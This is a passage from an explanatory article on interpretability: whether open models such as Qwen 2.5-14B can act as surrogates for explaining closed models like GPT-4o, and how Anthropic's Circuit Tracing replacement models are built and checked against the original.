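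Part of the agreement in predictions arises because both models are accurate. Two models that get most answers right will both favour "yes" on one group of questions and "no" on the other, which produces a high correlation even if their confidence varies differently within each group. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", agreement in predictions fell to 0.50, while agreement about sentences was 0.43. For "no", the figures were 0.41 and 0.43. Stanton and colleagues similarly found that distilled students agreed with their teacher largely because both were accurate.

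A surrogate can also mislead when its internals resemble those of the model it explains. The open models distributed their attention over the text in very similar ways, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. But one model's attention to a sentence was almost unrelated to how much deleting that sentence changed another model's answer ($r^2$ of 0.002).

An open model can still be a useful guide for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5-14B with GPT-4o on the third of questions where, judging by Qwen, one sentence supported the answer most strongly. Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o on 82 per cent of these questions, compared with 29 per cent for choosing at random and 63 per cent for choosing the sentence that shared most words with the question. On the other questions, Qwen succeeded only 47 per cent of the time. It is therefore best to measure how often the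 two models agree on which inputs matter before relying on an open model. This requires only the probabilities of a few likely words, but some companies don't provide even those, so Chlenski and colleagues could not test the Claude or GPT-5 models.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a surrogate for a language model by replacing many of the model's neurons with a larger set of units that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at a time. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong, so that its output matches the original's exactly. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the units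 work as the original does. The researchers test that by changing the corresponding signals in the original model and checking whether its output responds as the replacement predicts.
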